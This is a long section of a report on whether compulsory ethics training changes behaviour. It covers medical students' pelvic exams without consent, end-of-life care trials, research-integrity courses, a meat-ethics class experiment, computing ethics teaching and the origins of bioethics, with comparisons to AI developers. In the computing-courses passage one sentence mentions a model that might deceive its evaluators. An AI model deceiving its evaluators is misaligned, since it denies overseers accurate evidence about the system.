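Later studies suggest that some students know the rule but still break it. *Medical Student Experiences with Pelvic Exams Under Anesthesia* (Reddy, 2024) reviewed six studies published after 2012 in English-speaking countries. Students in all six thought it unethical to do the examination without consent, yet some students in three of the studies had done it. In four studies, students feared a poor evaluation if they refused, and in four, students were confused about their hospital's policy. Few people answered some of the surveys, so the results can't show how common the practice was.

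Students elsewhere describe similar pressure. In *The hidden hurdles of clinical clerkship*, a study of South Korean medical students, one group recalled a professor offering them the chance to perform a rectal examination on an anaesthetised patient who had not agreed to it. Another group had learned to introduce themselves and ask permission, but often skipped this with patients who could not communicate, to finish on time. Both groups had learned the principle, but the person grading them or the deadline mattered more.

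The frequency of pelvic exams without consent is easy to overstate. A study at the University of Oklahoma in the early 2000s is a common source for the claim that consent was rare. *Involuntary Pelvic Exams*, a policy page by RAINN, an American organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, reports that nearly 75% of the women examined there had not consented. *Pelvic Exam Laws in the United States* (Plantak, Alter and colleagues, 2023) instead reports that nearly 75% of the students were unsure whether anyone had obtained consent. The second finding does not show that the women had not consented, but a student who examines a woman without knowing whether she agreed has still ignored what the course taught.

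California passed the first law against the practice in 2003. Plantak and colleagues found such laws in 20 states by November 2022, but they missed at least one, in Maryland. Wisconsin became the 29th state with such a law in August 2025, according to Illinois Law's *Wilson witnesses bill she provided written testimony for be signed into law* (2025). The lawyers Achenbach and Long (2026) describe another in Indiana, which took effect in July 2026.

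In April 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays hospitals for treating older and poorer patients, issued *Revisions and clarifications to Hospital Interpretive Guidelines for Informed Consent* (2024). CMS told inspectors to check that hospitals' consent policies and forms let patients make informed decisions. The guidance specifically covers examinations that students perform for training, including breast, pelvic, prostate and rectal examinations. A hospital that ignores it risks losing federal funding. RAINN objects that the guidance applies only to institutions that receive this money, and that it does not put doctors' licences at risk or give patients a way to start an investigation.

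Some doctors thought the laws unnecessary. Robert Silver, who chaired obstetrics and gynaecology at the University of Utah Hospital, told Medical Xpress (2019) that patients there already gave permission before a student examined them. That may have been true at his hospital, and Plantak and colleagues describe the practice as waning, so some hospitals may have changed before any law required it. The researchers did not test whether the laws changed what happens in operating theatres. Ten of the 20 laws they found require "informed consent" without specifying whether a spoken agreement is enough.

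The dates do show that, after two decades or more of ethics teaching, legislators and regulators still thought they had to write a specific rule for something that general consent law and almost every ethics syllabus already covered.

### Care of the dying

In the late 1980s, researchers at five American teaching hospitals began a study of seriously ill patients called SUPPORT (Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments). They published the main results in *JAMA* in 1995. In the first phase, they observed the care of 4,301 patients without trying to change it. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients did not want resuscitation. Doctors wrote almost half of all do-not-resuscitate orders in the last two days of the patient's life. Relatives reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had been in moderate or severe pain at least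 half the time.

This was more than a decade after the Quinlan ruling made end-of-life treatment a national issue. It is a fairer test of ethics courses than the 1977 cancer survey, because residents do much of the daily work in teaching hospitals, and residents in 1990 had been medical students in the 1980s, when most schools taught some ethics. Knowing what a patient wants is also a core part of any ethics syllabus. Still, nobody compared doctors who had taken an ethics course with doctors who had not, and care might have been worse without the teaching.

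In the second phase the researchers tried to fix the problems. They gave doctors estimates of each patient's chances of survival and disability, and assigned specially trained nurses to ask patients and families what they wanted and tell the doctors. A comparison group received usual care. Across 4,804 patients, these measures made no significant difference. Doctors knew no more about patients' wishes and didn't write do-not-resuscitate orders any earlier. Dying patients spent as long in intensive care and had as much pain.

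SUPPORT did not test ethics teaching, but it was based on an assumption that many advocates of ethics courses share, that doctors would behave differently once they had better information and someone to help them talk. The trial is strong evidence against that assumption, at least for hospital care near death. Ethics consultation has done somewhat better in trials, mainly where a dispute had already started and everyone knew there was a decision to make.

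The Patient Self-Determination Act of 1991, which followed the Cruzan case, had the same aim. Aulisio explains that hospitals have to tell patients about their rights and offer them information about advance directives. These are documents in which people set out what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves, or name someone to decide for them.

SUPPORT had enrolled patients before and after the Act, so its researchers could compare the two groups. In 1997 Joan Teno and other members of the team reported that hospitals had become much better at recording directives that patients already had, but that the directives had little effect on decisions about resuscitation. Hospitals had complied with the part of the Act that an inspector could check in a patient's notes.

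Court rulings had a clearer effect on one part of care, the withdrawal of respirators. Aulisio notes that this was far from standard practice when the Quinlan case began. Within a generation it was an ordinary decision in intensive care. The Quinlan ruling had removed the threat of prosecution in such cases, and many doctors had probably been willing to stop treatment for some time but were afraid to.

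### Doctors with and without ethics courses

A more direct test is to compare doctors who took an ethics course with doctors who did not. *Does teaching medical ethics ensure good knowledge, attitude, and reported practice?* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 comparison of junior doctors connected to Patan Academy of Health Sciences, a teaching hospital near Kathmandu, Nepal. Of these doctors, 54 had studied ethics formally at medical school and 60 had not. All read ten short cases and answered questions about what had gone wrong, which principle was involved and what they would do.

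The doctors who had been taught ethics averaged 28.3 out of 42, against 23.3 for the others. The gap was widest on a case about telling a patient the truth, where 69% of the taught doctors and 10% of the untaught chose the best course of action. The two groups did almost equally well on withdrawing treatment (83% and 80%), and the untaught doctors did better on a case about contraception (55% against 43%).

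These results are encouraging, but the comparison is weak. The researchers emailed their questionnaire to possible participants and stopped collecting replies when they had enough, so the groups may not represent other doctors. All the taught doctors had studied in Nepal, while 63% of the untaught had studied abroad. Any difference between the medical schools, or between the students they admit, would look like an effect of ethics teaching, a problem known as a selection effect.

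The test also favoured the taught group. Most of them had graduated from Patan, and the researchers based the cases partly on experiences Patan students had described in their assessed ethics presentations. Some questions asked doctors to name the principle at stake, such as autonomy or justice, which tests whether they know the vocabulary taught in an ethics course. The practice scores come from an online form asking doctors what they would do, and a doctor who chooses the honest answer there may still give in when a family asks him to keep quiet.

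The result is a little stronger because the untaught doctors had worked longer, ten months on average against under six. In an earlier survey of 72 Patan doctors, Shrestha and colleagues found that those with more years of practice reported better conduct, so experience should have favoured the untaught group. The survey finding also means that doctors learn some good conduct at work, with or without a course.

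Researchers could get better evidence by comparing a school's graduates from just before and just after it introduced the course, and checking that graduates of schools without one had not changed in the same way. The measure could be complaints, patients' reports or consent records. This comparison was possible in the United States in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when schools were adopting the requirement at different times, but it is much harder now that almost every school teaches the subject. Evidence on teaching the pelvic examination is similarly limited. A 2026 review, *Pelvic Examination in Undergraduate Medical Education*, found that studies of this teaching, including the teaching of consent, mostly measure what students learn and offer little evidence about behaviour or patients' care.

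### Rival explanations, and what teaching may have added

Other influences fit the timing of the change better than courses do. Informed consent law and the Patient's Bill of Rights both came before required courses were common, and lawsuits gave practicing doctors of all ages a reason to change at once. Patients were also demanding more say. According to CancerNetwork, an oncology news site, this changed what doctors meant by benefiting a patient. They had equated what was good for the patient with what was medically best, but now they have to ask about the patient's own beliefs and goals.

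Defenders of ethics teaching have two good replies. One is that courses may maintain a norm that something else created. Even after most doctors told patients the truth, each new class still had to learn to do so, and why. This is hard to test in the United States, where nearly every student hears the same lesson from both teachers and senior doctors. The Nepalese survey gives weak evidence, because the norm was weaker there. Only 31% of the doctors in the earlier Patan survey chose the best answer on truth-telling, so the younger doctors who did well in 2017 probably didn't learn the norm just by copying their seniors. If their answers reflect what they do, the course taught a norm that was not yet common in their hospital.

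The other reply is that ethics teaching supplied the language for laws and policies. This claim is stronger for bioethics as a field than for required courses. Judges used the phrase "informed consent" before medical schools hired their first philosophers. But bioethicists helped bring about the laws on pelvic examinations. ABA Journal's *Pelvic exams performed without patients' permission spur new legislation* notes that many press reports from 2018 onward cited an article by the ethicist Phoebe Friesen in the journal *Bioethics*. Friesen could write it because universities employ people to study such questions, and they would do so even if no medical student had to take an ethics course.

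Shrestha and colleagues recount that in 1989 Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and one of the founders of American bioethics, conceded that there was little evidence that ethics courses improve doctors' behaviour, but added that nobody had shown that biochemistry courses do so either. This is a fair defence of keeping ethics in the curriculum, but it gives no reason to credit the courses with particular changes in practice. In the case of cancer, the dates rule out the courses as the main cause.

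Students may have helped by speaking out, which a test of their own conduct would not detect. CMS lists students among those who had voiced concern about examinations without consent, and medical students have testified to state legislatures in favour of the new laws. A course on consent may have given some of them the confidence to object publicly when they could not object to a surgeon who was grading them. But many people who have never studied ethics also think it wrong to examine an unconscious woman without her consent, so some of these students would probably have objected anyway.

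## Does compulsory ethics training change how researchers and engineers behave?

AI developers have more in common with laboratory scientists than with doctors. Both work in teams on problems few outsiders can judge, compete to publish or release results first, and seldom meet the people they might harm. Ethics training has been compulsory for many American scientists for over thirty years. It is called training in the responsible conduct of research, and it covers topics such as faked data, authorship credit, conflicts of interest and the treatment of research subjects.

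### Two funders, two rules

The requirement came from the agencies that pay for research, not from accreditors or examining boards. In December 1989 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, told universities that their applications for its training grants had to describe how they taught the subject. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences, including much of academic computer science, had few such formal rules until Congress ordered it to act through the America COMPETES Act of 2007. The resulting policy took effect in January 2010.

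NIH's *Update on the Requirement for Instruction in the Responsible Conduct of Research* (2009) describes what an acceptable course looks like, while NSF asked each university to certify that it had a plan for "appropriate training" and let the university decide what that training would include.

| | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take the training | Trainees and fellows on its training and career grants | Students and postdoctoral researchers on its research grants, and since 2023 faculty and senior staff |
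| Hours | Generally at least eight | No minimum |
| Frequency | At each career stage, and at least every four years | No rule |
| Format | Discussion with faculty; online courses alone are not enough | No rule |
| Check on the plan | Grant reviewers read it, and NIH withholds money until it is acceptable | The university certifies that a plan exists |

Before writing its rule, NSF paid for a workshop at the National Academy of Engineering in August 2008. The workshop concluded that online courses without an instructor were inadequate and that teaching ethics only once was not enough. *America COMPETES at 5 years* (Phillips, Nestor and colleagues, 2017) examined how leading research universities had responded to the rule by 2015. Of the 91 universities whose plans the study could analyse, 75 (82%) let trainees satisfy the requirement entirely online. Most of these used modules from the Collaborative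 Institutional Training Initiative (CITI), a provider of online compliance courses. At five universities, undergraduates could meet the requirement by receiving a handout.

NSF's own inspectors found much the same in a broader sample. In 2013 they contacted 48 institutions covered by the rule. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Review of Institutions' Implementation of NSF's Responsible Conduct of Research Requirements* (2017) reports that 11 of them had no plan when first contacted. Nine of the 11 were small, and eight of the 11 then produced a plan. Some institutions counted laboratory safety or data security training as ethics training, and one or more required only that trainees read an introductory booklet. The inspectors could not call any of this insufficient, because NSF had never defined what was sufficient, although Congress had expected it to issue written guidelines.

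Trainees who had taken only the online modules told the inspectors that the advice was basic, repetitive or irrelevant to their research, and that they regretted having no chance to discuss cases. About 65% of those who expressed a preference wanted interactive teaching. Yet at a university that offered both formats and recorded the choices, only 5% chose the course in person. Busy people may think the longer course is better and still take the shorter one, so a department that offers a choice between an AI safety seminar and a set of videos should expect nearly everyone to choose the videos.

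NSF and NIH rules can lead to different training at the same university. Under the University of Rhode Island's *Responsible Conduct of Research (RCR) Education Plan* (2025), people on NSF grants take two online CITI courses, one on research conduct and one on export controls, while people on NIH training grants take eight hours of teaching that includes discussion with faculty.

Congress amended the NSF requirement in 2022. The U.S. Code (2022) now extends it to faculty and senior staff, and adds training for mentors and training on research security and export controls. According to the University of Oklahoma's *Responsible Conduct of Research* page, the wider rule applies to proposals submitted after July 2023. NIH has loosened its rule slightly. Its *FY 2022 Updated Guidance* (2022) accepts discussion by video, though not as the only form of teaching.

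### What the courses teach

Phillips and the inspectors measured what universities offered, not what trainees did afterwards. Other researchers have combined evaluations of ethics courses for scientists in meta-analyses, converting the studies' results to a common scale and averaging them. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* (2023) cites two, by Antes and colleagues (2009) and Watts and colleagues (2017).

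Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations and found a modest overall benefit. Watts and colleagues analysed 66 studies, covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants, and judged that courses had become more effective. This research usually measures effects with Cohen's d, the difference in average scores between trained and untrained people (or before and after a course) divided by the spread of the scores. A related analysis from 2017 compared teaching approaches and found an effect of 0.31 for general discussion of ethics, 0.37 for teaching people to follow norms, and 0.50 for practice in making professional decisions, the most effective approach. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would score higher than about 64% of untrained people with an effect of 0.37, and about 69% with an effect of 0.50.

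These are respectable results for a few hours of teaching, but they mostly reflect performance on tests. Like evaluations of medical courses, these evaluations measured things such as knowledge, awareness of ethical issues and decisions about written cases. The size of the effect in the 2009 analysis also depended on the outcome measured and the researchers' field.

The better courses in the 2009 analysis used cases, involved participants actively and let them practise realistic decisions. They also tended to be separate seminars rather than sessions within existing courses. An analysis of the 2017 data by teaching format found that online teaching worked best for compliance rules, face-to-face teaching worked best for ways of thinking through a problem, and courses mixing the two did best overall. The online modules that most NSF plans accepted are therefore suited to teaching the rules,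 the part of ethics that trainees can most easily look up.

### Training and mentoring against later misconduct

In 2002 researchers surveyed 7,760 American scientists with NIH support about their own behaviour. Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have...*, compared their answers with the ethics training and mentoring each scientist reported. They looked at eight kinds of questionable conduct, including misuse of funds, cutting corners and mishandling data, and adjusted for sex, field and type of doctorate.

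Training was not consistently associated with better conduct. Early-career scientists with ethics training were more likely to report problems with data. Mid-career scientists who had taken a separate ethics course and also been taught ethics within other courses were less likely to report problems in three of the eight categories: policy, use of funds and cutting corners.

Mentoring had a clearer relationship with conduct. Early-career scientists whose mentors had talked to them about ethics, research or personal matters reported fewer problems, while those whose mentors had advised them on money and professional survival reported more. A senior colleague who explains how to keep a laboratory funded may also pass on which corners people cut to do it. This is the research equivalent of medical training's hidden curriculum, and here a survey has linked it to conduct.

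The survey has serious limits. Adjusted response rates were 43% for early-career and 52% for mid-career scientists, and those with more to hide had less reason to reply. Training may also make scientists better at recognising their own breaches, which would make it look harmful. If the eight categories are independent, a useless course has about a one in three chance of appearing to affect at least one of them at the usual 5% threshold. The result for data problems among early-career scientists is therefore weak evidence that training does harm. But if compulsory training had a large protective effect, it should have appeared in more than a few categories.

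In *The Contrary Research Environment*, from the 2008 workshop, Melissa Anderson described ethics instruction as wielding "a soft sword" against what scientists see every day. Most scientists think their field is highly competitive, many see colleagues break its norms regularly, and some believe that peer review favours established names. Anderson wanted ethics teachers to work inside laboratories alongside scientists, on specific habits such as cutting corners, and did not propose abandoning the training.

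Newer studies have not changed this conclusion. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes an attempt to improve on courses with a short writing exercise, meant to make scientists want to act consistently with their principles. The scientists then judged a list of dubious practices. The exercise did not make the practices seem less acceptable and, if anything, seemed to lead people to rationalise. The paper also cites earlier work in which training left researchers overconfident about their ability to handle ethical problems.

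*Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey in Ethiopia, found no significant link between earlier ethics training and misconduct, though it notes that other studies have found training strongly protective. According to *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training*, one reason for the conflict is that courses differ so much in their aims and methods that their results are hard to compare. It cites the ethics educator Michael Kalichman, who says nobody knows whether such courses work.

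### A class that changed what students bought

The best evidence that ethics teaching can change conduct comes from a university canteen. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, describes an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. The philosophers assigned about half the students to a session on the ethics of eating meat and the rest to one on charitable giving. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes in a small class led by a teaching assistant.

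The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the session. In the meat ethics group, the share of larger purchases (at least $4.99) that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. In the charity group it stayed at 52%. In a questionnaire, 43% of the meat ethics group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

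This design avoids most of the problems in the studies of doctors and scientists. The comparison group took the same philosophy classes, so an interest in ethics can't explain the difference. Receipts record what students bought, and students buying lunch were probably not trying to please a teacher. The researchers could not tell whether the article, the video, the discussion or the teaching assistant caused the difference. Students may also have eaten more meat off campus.

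The same team then tested whether the video mattered. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 730 students read an article and discussed it, and half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases overall, and the film made no detectable difference. This study is weaker evidence than the first, because the receipts came from only 113 students and there was no untaught group to rule out a general decline in meat buying. But its result is consistent with the first study's, and it suggests that argument and discussion can change behavior without shocking pictures.

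The change can also last. The economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues ran a separate trial at an American college, where some students heard a 50-minute talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. They cut their meat purchases by five to six percentage points, and the difference persisted over three years.

So a single hour of teaching can change what people do outside the classroom, without any reward or penalty. In this case, students made the decision every day, could change it easily, and didn't need anyone's permission. An AI engineer makes some decisions like this, such as whether to run one more safety test before asking for review or whether to record an odd result, and a class might well affect those. Delaying a release is different because the decision belongs to a team with a deadline and a manager, and an engineer who asks for a delay has something to lose.

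More study of ethics does not reliably change behavior more. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that ethicists were far more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating meat is wrong, but not clearly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. People who have thought about a question for decades may have settled into their habits, while first-year students choosing their own meals are still forming theirs. If so, teaching students before they start work has an advantage over training senior staff, though students have less power to use what they learn.

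### Ethics in computing degrees

Computing has had its own ethics requirement for decades. ABET, which accredits American degrees in computing and engineering, requires computing graduates to recognise their professional responsibilities and make judgements that take account of law and ethics. Departments decide how to teach this. Accreditation is voluntary, and some leading computer science departments do not have it.

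For a long time, computing students usually learned ethics in a separate course on computers and society, often late in the degree. In the late 2010s a different model, known as embedded ethics, spread from Harvard, where philosophers wrote short ethics modules for technical courses. A machine learning class, for example, might spend a session on what it means for a lending algorithm to be fair. The modules take only an hour or two from each course, which avoids the shortage of teaching time that held back medical schools. Supporters also think students will see ethics as part of engineering if their algorithms teacher makes room for it.

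The 2009 meta-analysis seems to point the other way, since separate seminars did better than sessions inside existing courses. But it compared different courses taught by different people, so the seminars may have done better because they had more hours or more motivated students. It also did not cover the newer computing modules. Both models might work if the embedded sessions add up to enough time across a degree, but a department that uses them to save hours should not expect the results of a full seminar.

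Evaluations of embedded ethics modules have mostly measured attitudes. Computer scientists and philosophers at the University of Toronto reported in 2022 that students whose course included a module became more interested in the ethics of technology and more confident about handling ethical questions than students in comparison courses. Interest and confidence are the easiest outcomes to change, and greater confidence is not clearly a benefit, because there is evidence that research ethics training can make people overconfident.

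What computing courses assess may be a bigger problem than where they put the ethics. Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026), in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, analysed the syllabi and assignments of six AI-related courses in detail. They chose courses that covered harms such as bias, surveillance and misinformation, but the courses explained these harms differently. Those with strong technical content usually showed how a choice of data or model could cause harm but gave less attention to how organisations govern AI. Those with strong social criticism often left out the technical cause. Projects and discussions involved skills such as weighing the interests of the people affected or working with other disciplines, but instructors seldom assessed these skills explicitly.

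This finding is preliminary because it covers only six courses, but the gap matters for AI safety. A student could finish a course able to explain how a model might deceive its evaluators without ever having practised telling a product manager that an evaluation had failed. Decision practice, which did best in the research ethics analyses, is closer to the second task.

### Whether a professional code changes developers' choices

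Professions also try to shape conduct by publishing codes of ethics, which ethics courses often teach. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, has one. In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested its effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants read 11 short scenarios about ethical problems at work and chose what to do. The choices of those told to consider the ACM code were not detectably different from the choices of those who had not seen it.

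The result is evidence against the idea that giving engineers a document will change their decisions. It is weaker evidence about teaching, since nobody explained the code or discussed a case with the participants. The study was also small. If the two groups were about equal, each had around 84 people, and a simple comparison of that size would often miss an effect of 0.37, the size that research ethics courses produce by teaching norms. Using 11 scenarios per person would have made a miss somewhat less likely. The outcome was a stated choice about an imaginary case, where doing the right thing requires no sacrifice. A code that has no effect there is unlikely to have more effect at work, unless employers or colleagues enforce it.

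### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences, required everyone who submitted a paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. The rule reached all of these practising AI researchers, many of them in mid-career, in a single year, whereas a required university course would take decades to do that.

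*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) describes the official guidance on these statements as limited. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting theoretical papers could say that they foresaw no effect on society. A survey it cites found confusion among researchers about how the statements would be assessed, and a wish for examples. Other academics wrote an unofficial guide with questions to ask and sample statements.

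Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Authors wrote about privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and the robustness of systems, and some suggested ways to reduce harm. The statements varied in how specific and how certain they sounded. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) collected all 1,898 statements from the conference for others to study, and examined how authors' engagement, themes and balance between good and bad effects differed by subject, country and type of employer.

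These analyses show that a conference can get almost two thousand groups of researchers to write about the consequences of their work, but not that the research changed. Authors wrote the statement with the paper, after choosing the question, building the system and running the experiments. An author who had dropped a project because of its risks would have left no statement to analyse. To detect a change in conduct, researchers would have to follow the same people's later choices of project, or ask them during a project what they had changed and why.

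There is still a reasonable case for the requirement. Writing about harm in papers that colleagues will read might slowly make it normal to discuss harm, as writing up methods makes it normal to describe them fully. That would take many years under the same rule, and the statement was required for only one. In 2021 the organisers replaced it with a checklist, which asks about possible negative effects on society as well as limitations, data and whether others could reproduce the results. Authors can answer "no" or "not applicable" and explain why.

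The checklist has lasted, and the conference later began to reject papers submitted without one. It is far easier to enforce than the 2020 statement, because nobody had agreed how to judge the statement's quality. But it is much harder to tell from a short answer on a form than from a paragraph whether a researcher has thought about harm, so the change also made it harder to find out whether the requirement is working.

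## Who became the bioethicists, and who gave them authority?

Ethics teaching may have done little to change how doctors and scientists behave, but during the same decades Americans began to turn to different experts on medical ethics. By the mid-1980s, courts, national commissions, hospitals and medical schools were consulting philosophers, theologians and lawyers who called themselves bioethicists.

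### The founders

In 1927 the pharmacologist Chauncey Leake reissued the English book on which the American Medical Association (AMA) had modelled its 1847 code. He thought the book dealt with etiquette, not ethics, and asked philosophers to examine medicine. The Institute of Medicine dates the first serious response from an academic outside medicine to 1953, when Joseph Fletcher wrote *Morals and Medicine*. Fletcher taught moral theology at an Episcopal seminary in Massachusetts, and his book covered subjects such as euthanasia, truth-telling and abortion.

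Theologians led the way partly because American philosophers of the time mostly studied what moral words mean, not which actions are right. As late as 1977, the British philosopher R. M. Hare said that a philosopher's main contribution to medical ethics was to clarify "tricky words". Theologians had moral positions of their own, and the most prominent theologian, Paul Ramsey of Princeton, based *The Patient as Person* (1970) on the biblical idea of covenant, a bond of faithfulness. Theologians also used this idea to justify informed consent.

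Philosophers joined bioethics in large numbers from 1974, after the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War had drawn many of them to practical questions. Daniel Callahan, co-founder of the Hastings Center, recalled that they found the theologians vague and sectarian, and that he struggled to get them to tolerate theologians at meetings. The National Commission, which Congress created in 1974, strengthened the philosophers' position because a public body needed arguments that people of any religion could accept, and philosophers and lawyers could supply them.

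### The money

The historian Tina Stevens (2014) writes in *The History of Bioethics* that the Hastings Center started in 1969 with a loan from Callahan's mother. She adds that Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin wanted independence, so they stayed out of universities and at first refused corporate money. By the end of the first year they had grants from John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation and others. They had expected a staff of five at most, but by the end of the 1970s they had 15 and a budget of about $1 million. Their summer workshops gave many people their first systematic introduction to bioethics.

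The Kennedy Institute was part of a university from the start. The Kennedy Foundation gave Georgetown $1.35 million to establish it, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its staff built a research library and edited an encyclopedia of bioethics.

Muehlhauser's report for Open Philanthropy estimates that $10–20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics, and that the field would have grown much more slowly without it. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who study the sociology and history of bioethics, think the field would probably have failed at the start without support from foundations and federal agencies. But they know of no research comparing the field's funding sources over time, so Muehlhauser's figure is hard to check.

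Callahan recalled that none of the large national foundations that had supported the Hastings Center made regular bioethics grants after the 1980s. Only about 5% of the 1,000 largest American foundations gave anything to bioethics between 1995 and 1998. By then, accreditors required medical schools to teach ethics and hospitals to have a process for handling ethical issues, so both had a reason to keep paying some bioethicists.

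### Why doctors lost control of medical ethics

American doctors lost authority over medical ethics, while European doctors, who faced the same new technology, kept theirs. Baker attributes the difference to the AMA's long-standing policy of leaving its principles to each doctor's conscience. When legislators, judges and officials needed someone to speak for medicine on a moral question, the profession had no authoritative position to offer, so they went elsewhere. Baker compares this to Prohibition, when cola makers filled the gap in the market left by the ban on alcohol.

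The Royal Dutch Medical Association, by contrast, negotiated the practice of euthanasia with legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. In Britain, the National Health Service limited dialysis to younger patients, and no bioethicists protested. Doctors' control was not obviously better for patients, since older people in Britain lost access to a life-saving treatment with little public debate.

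American doctors did not give up their authority willingly. When Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission in 1968, the transplant surgeon Christiaan Barnard called it "an insult to your doctors". His teacher Owen Wangensteen could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help, and said that "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best". These surgeons were defending each doctor's freedom to decide, which the AMA's policy protected. They wanted to keep outsiders away without having the profession set firm rules of its own, so their resistance counts less against Baker than it seems to.

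Stevens tells a different story, in which doctors and scientists were the first to call for outside help. In 1957 an international congress of anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII when doctors should start and stop resuscitation. At a conference in 1963, geneticists who remembered the physicists' regrets over the atomic bomb said that biologists had a duty to warn the public about their discoveries. If Stevens is right, some of the outsiders were invited. Baker's more recent work also credits whistleblowers and activists. Wightman's essay *Meeting the Moment* (2026) lists some of the people Baker has in mind, including Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study.

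These accounts mostly explain different things. The AMA's silence helps explain why officials looked outside medicine, the scandals and troubled doctors explain why they needed help, and the foundations explain why trained people were available. Stevens warns that bioethicists, or social scientists who worked closely with them, wrote most of the histories, and that professional historians have done little systematic archival work.

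The bioethicist Carl Elliott, writing in the London Review of Books in the 2000s, noted that bioethics was about as old in Britain as in the United States and that British medical schools routinely taught it. Yet Britain had far fewer bioethics centres and chairs and no professional association specifically for bioethics, while the United States had two, each with about 1,500 members. Britain's smaller population explains some of the gap, but the contrast still gives Baker some support. It also suggests that compulsory teaching alone does not create a large profession, so AI safety courses might not enlarge the field by themselves.

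### The textbook and its four principles

In 1975 the philosopher Tom Beauchamp and the religious ethicist James Childress, both at the Kennedy Institute, began work on a book. At the end of 1976 Beauchamp also joined the staff of the National Commission, where his main task was to write the Belmont Report, a statement of the principles for research on human subjects. The Belmont Report has three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The book, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), has four:

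- **Autonomy:** let people who are able to decide for themselves do so.
- **Nonmaleficence:** avoid causing harm.
- **Beneficence:** act for the patient's good.
- **Justice:** share benefits and burdens fairly.

Beauchamp says he worked on the book and the Belmont Report at the same time, though many writers have assumed that the book grew out of the report. He therefore had a large part in both the government's statement of research ethics and the textbook that taught a generation of doctors.

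Suppose a woman with a gangrenous foot refuses an amputation that would probably save her life. Beneficence favours operating, and autonomy favours accepting her refusal. Nonmaleficence concerns the harm of losing a foot, and justice matters if she will need a scarce bed in intensive care. The principles do not settle the case, because the book gives them no fixed ranking, but a surgeon, a chaplain and a lawyer can use the same four terms to discuss where they disagree.

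When schools began to require ethics, instructors adopted Beauchamp and Childress's textbook. The medical profession had no textbook of its own, which Baker attributes to the lack of a market while the subject was optional. Ethics committee members also learned Beauchamp and Childress's vocabulary.

The book was probably only part of the reason the four principles spread. The syllabi that DuBois and Burkemper collected around 2000 had very few readings in common, so schools were not all teaching from one text. Students may have learned the principles mainly from teachers and committee members who already used them.

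### Who should teach?

The philosophers and theologians who joined medical schools in the 1970s often faced suspicion. According to *Lessons from a Bygone Medical Ethics Program* (2003), most schools were indifferent or hostile to the demand for ethics teaching, distrusted outside experts, and feared a zealous campaign to reform doctors.

People who wanted physicians to teach bioethics argued that physicians knew what it was like to make these decisions. Tom Koch, a critic of bioethics, complained that the field had let philosophers without medical training judge clinical choices far from the bedside. Students may also take ethics more seriously from someone who treats patients. Those who favored outsiders argued that a profession tends to defend its own interests, sometimes without noticing. The Institute of Medicine thought philosophers could correct for this by insisting on impartiality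 and consistent reasoning across cases.

The course evaluations mostly compared teaching methods rather than teachers' professions, so they do not settle this dispute. Teaching in medical schools also changed the philosophers, who published more often in medical journals than in philosophical ones and had to write in language that health professionals used. This made their work more useful to doctors, though critics later said it also made the philosophers less independent.

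There were too few trained teachers of either kind. Graduate programmes in bioethics appeared only in the 1980s, and by 1995 there were about a dozen. According to the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics' *A Decade of Impact and Influence*, Harvard created its division of medical ethics in 1985 and a fellowship programme in 1992. By then nearly every medical school had been teaching some ethics for years.

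A few schools hired ethicists, created departments and publicised them. Others acted only when accreditors required it, and gave the subject few staff and very small budgets. *Lessons from a Bygone Medical Ethics Program* describes American ethicists in 2003 as increasingly discouraged, even though the subject was by then compulsory.

Programmes that accreditors did not require were more vulnerable. At Brown University the philosopher Dan Brock started what Bioethics Today's *RIP* calls the first undergraduate major in bioethics. He later left for the National Institutes of Health, and the programme eventually ended. No medical accreditor required an undergraduate major, so the major's survival depended on the university's interest and on people like Brock.

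### Certificates and ordinary hospitals

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), which certifies ethics consultants, was formed in 1998, when the Society for Health and Human Values merged with two other groups. Certification is meant to show hospitals that a consultant has the necessary knowledge. An examination can test whether someone knows the law on consent, but it is less clear what would qualify a person to advise others on what is right. The sociologist Charles Bosk objected to licensing and certifying consultants.

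*It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* is a survey of how clinical ethicists are employed and paid. Of its 133 respondents, 28.6% held the certificate, and about half either held it or planned to take the examination within a year. Of the 129 who gave their highest degree, 58% had a PhD and 23% a medical degree. About 53% had a degree focused on bioethics, but only eight of the 30 physicians did.

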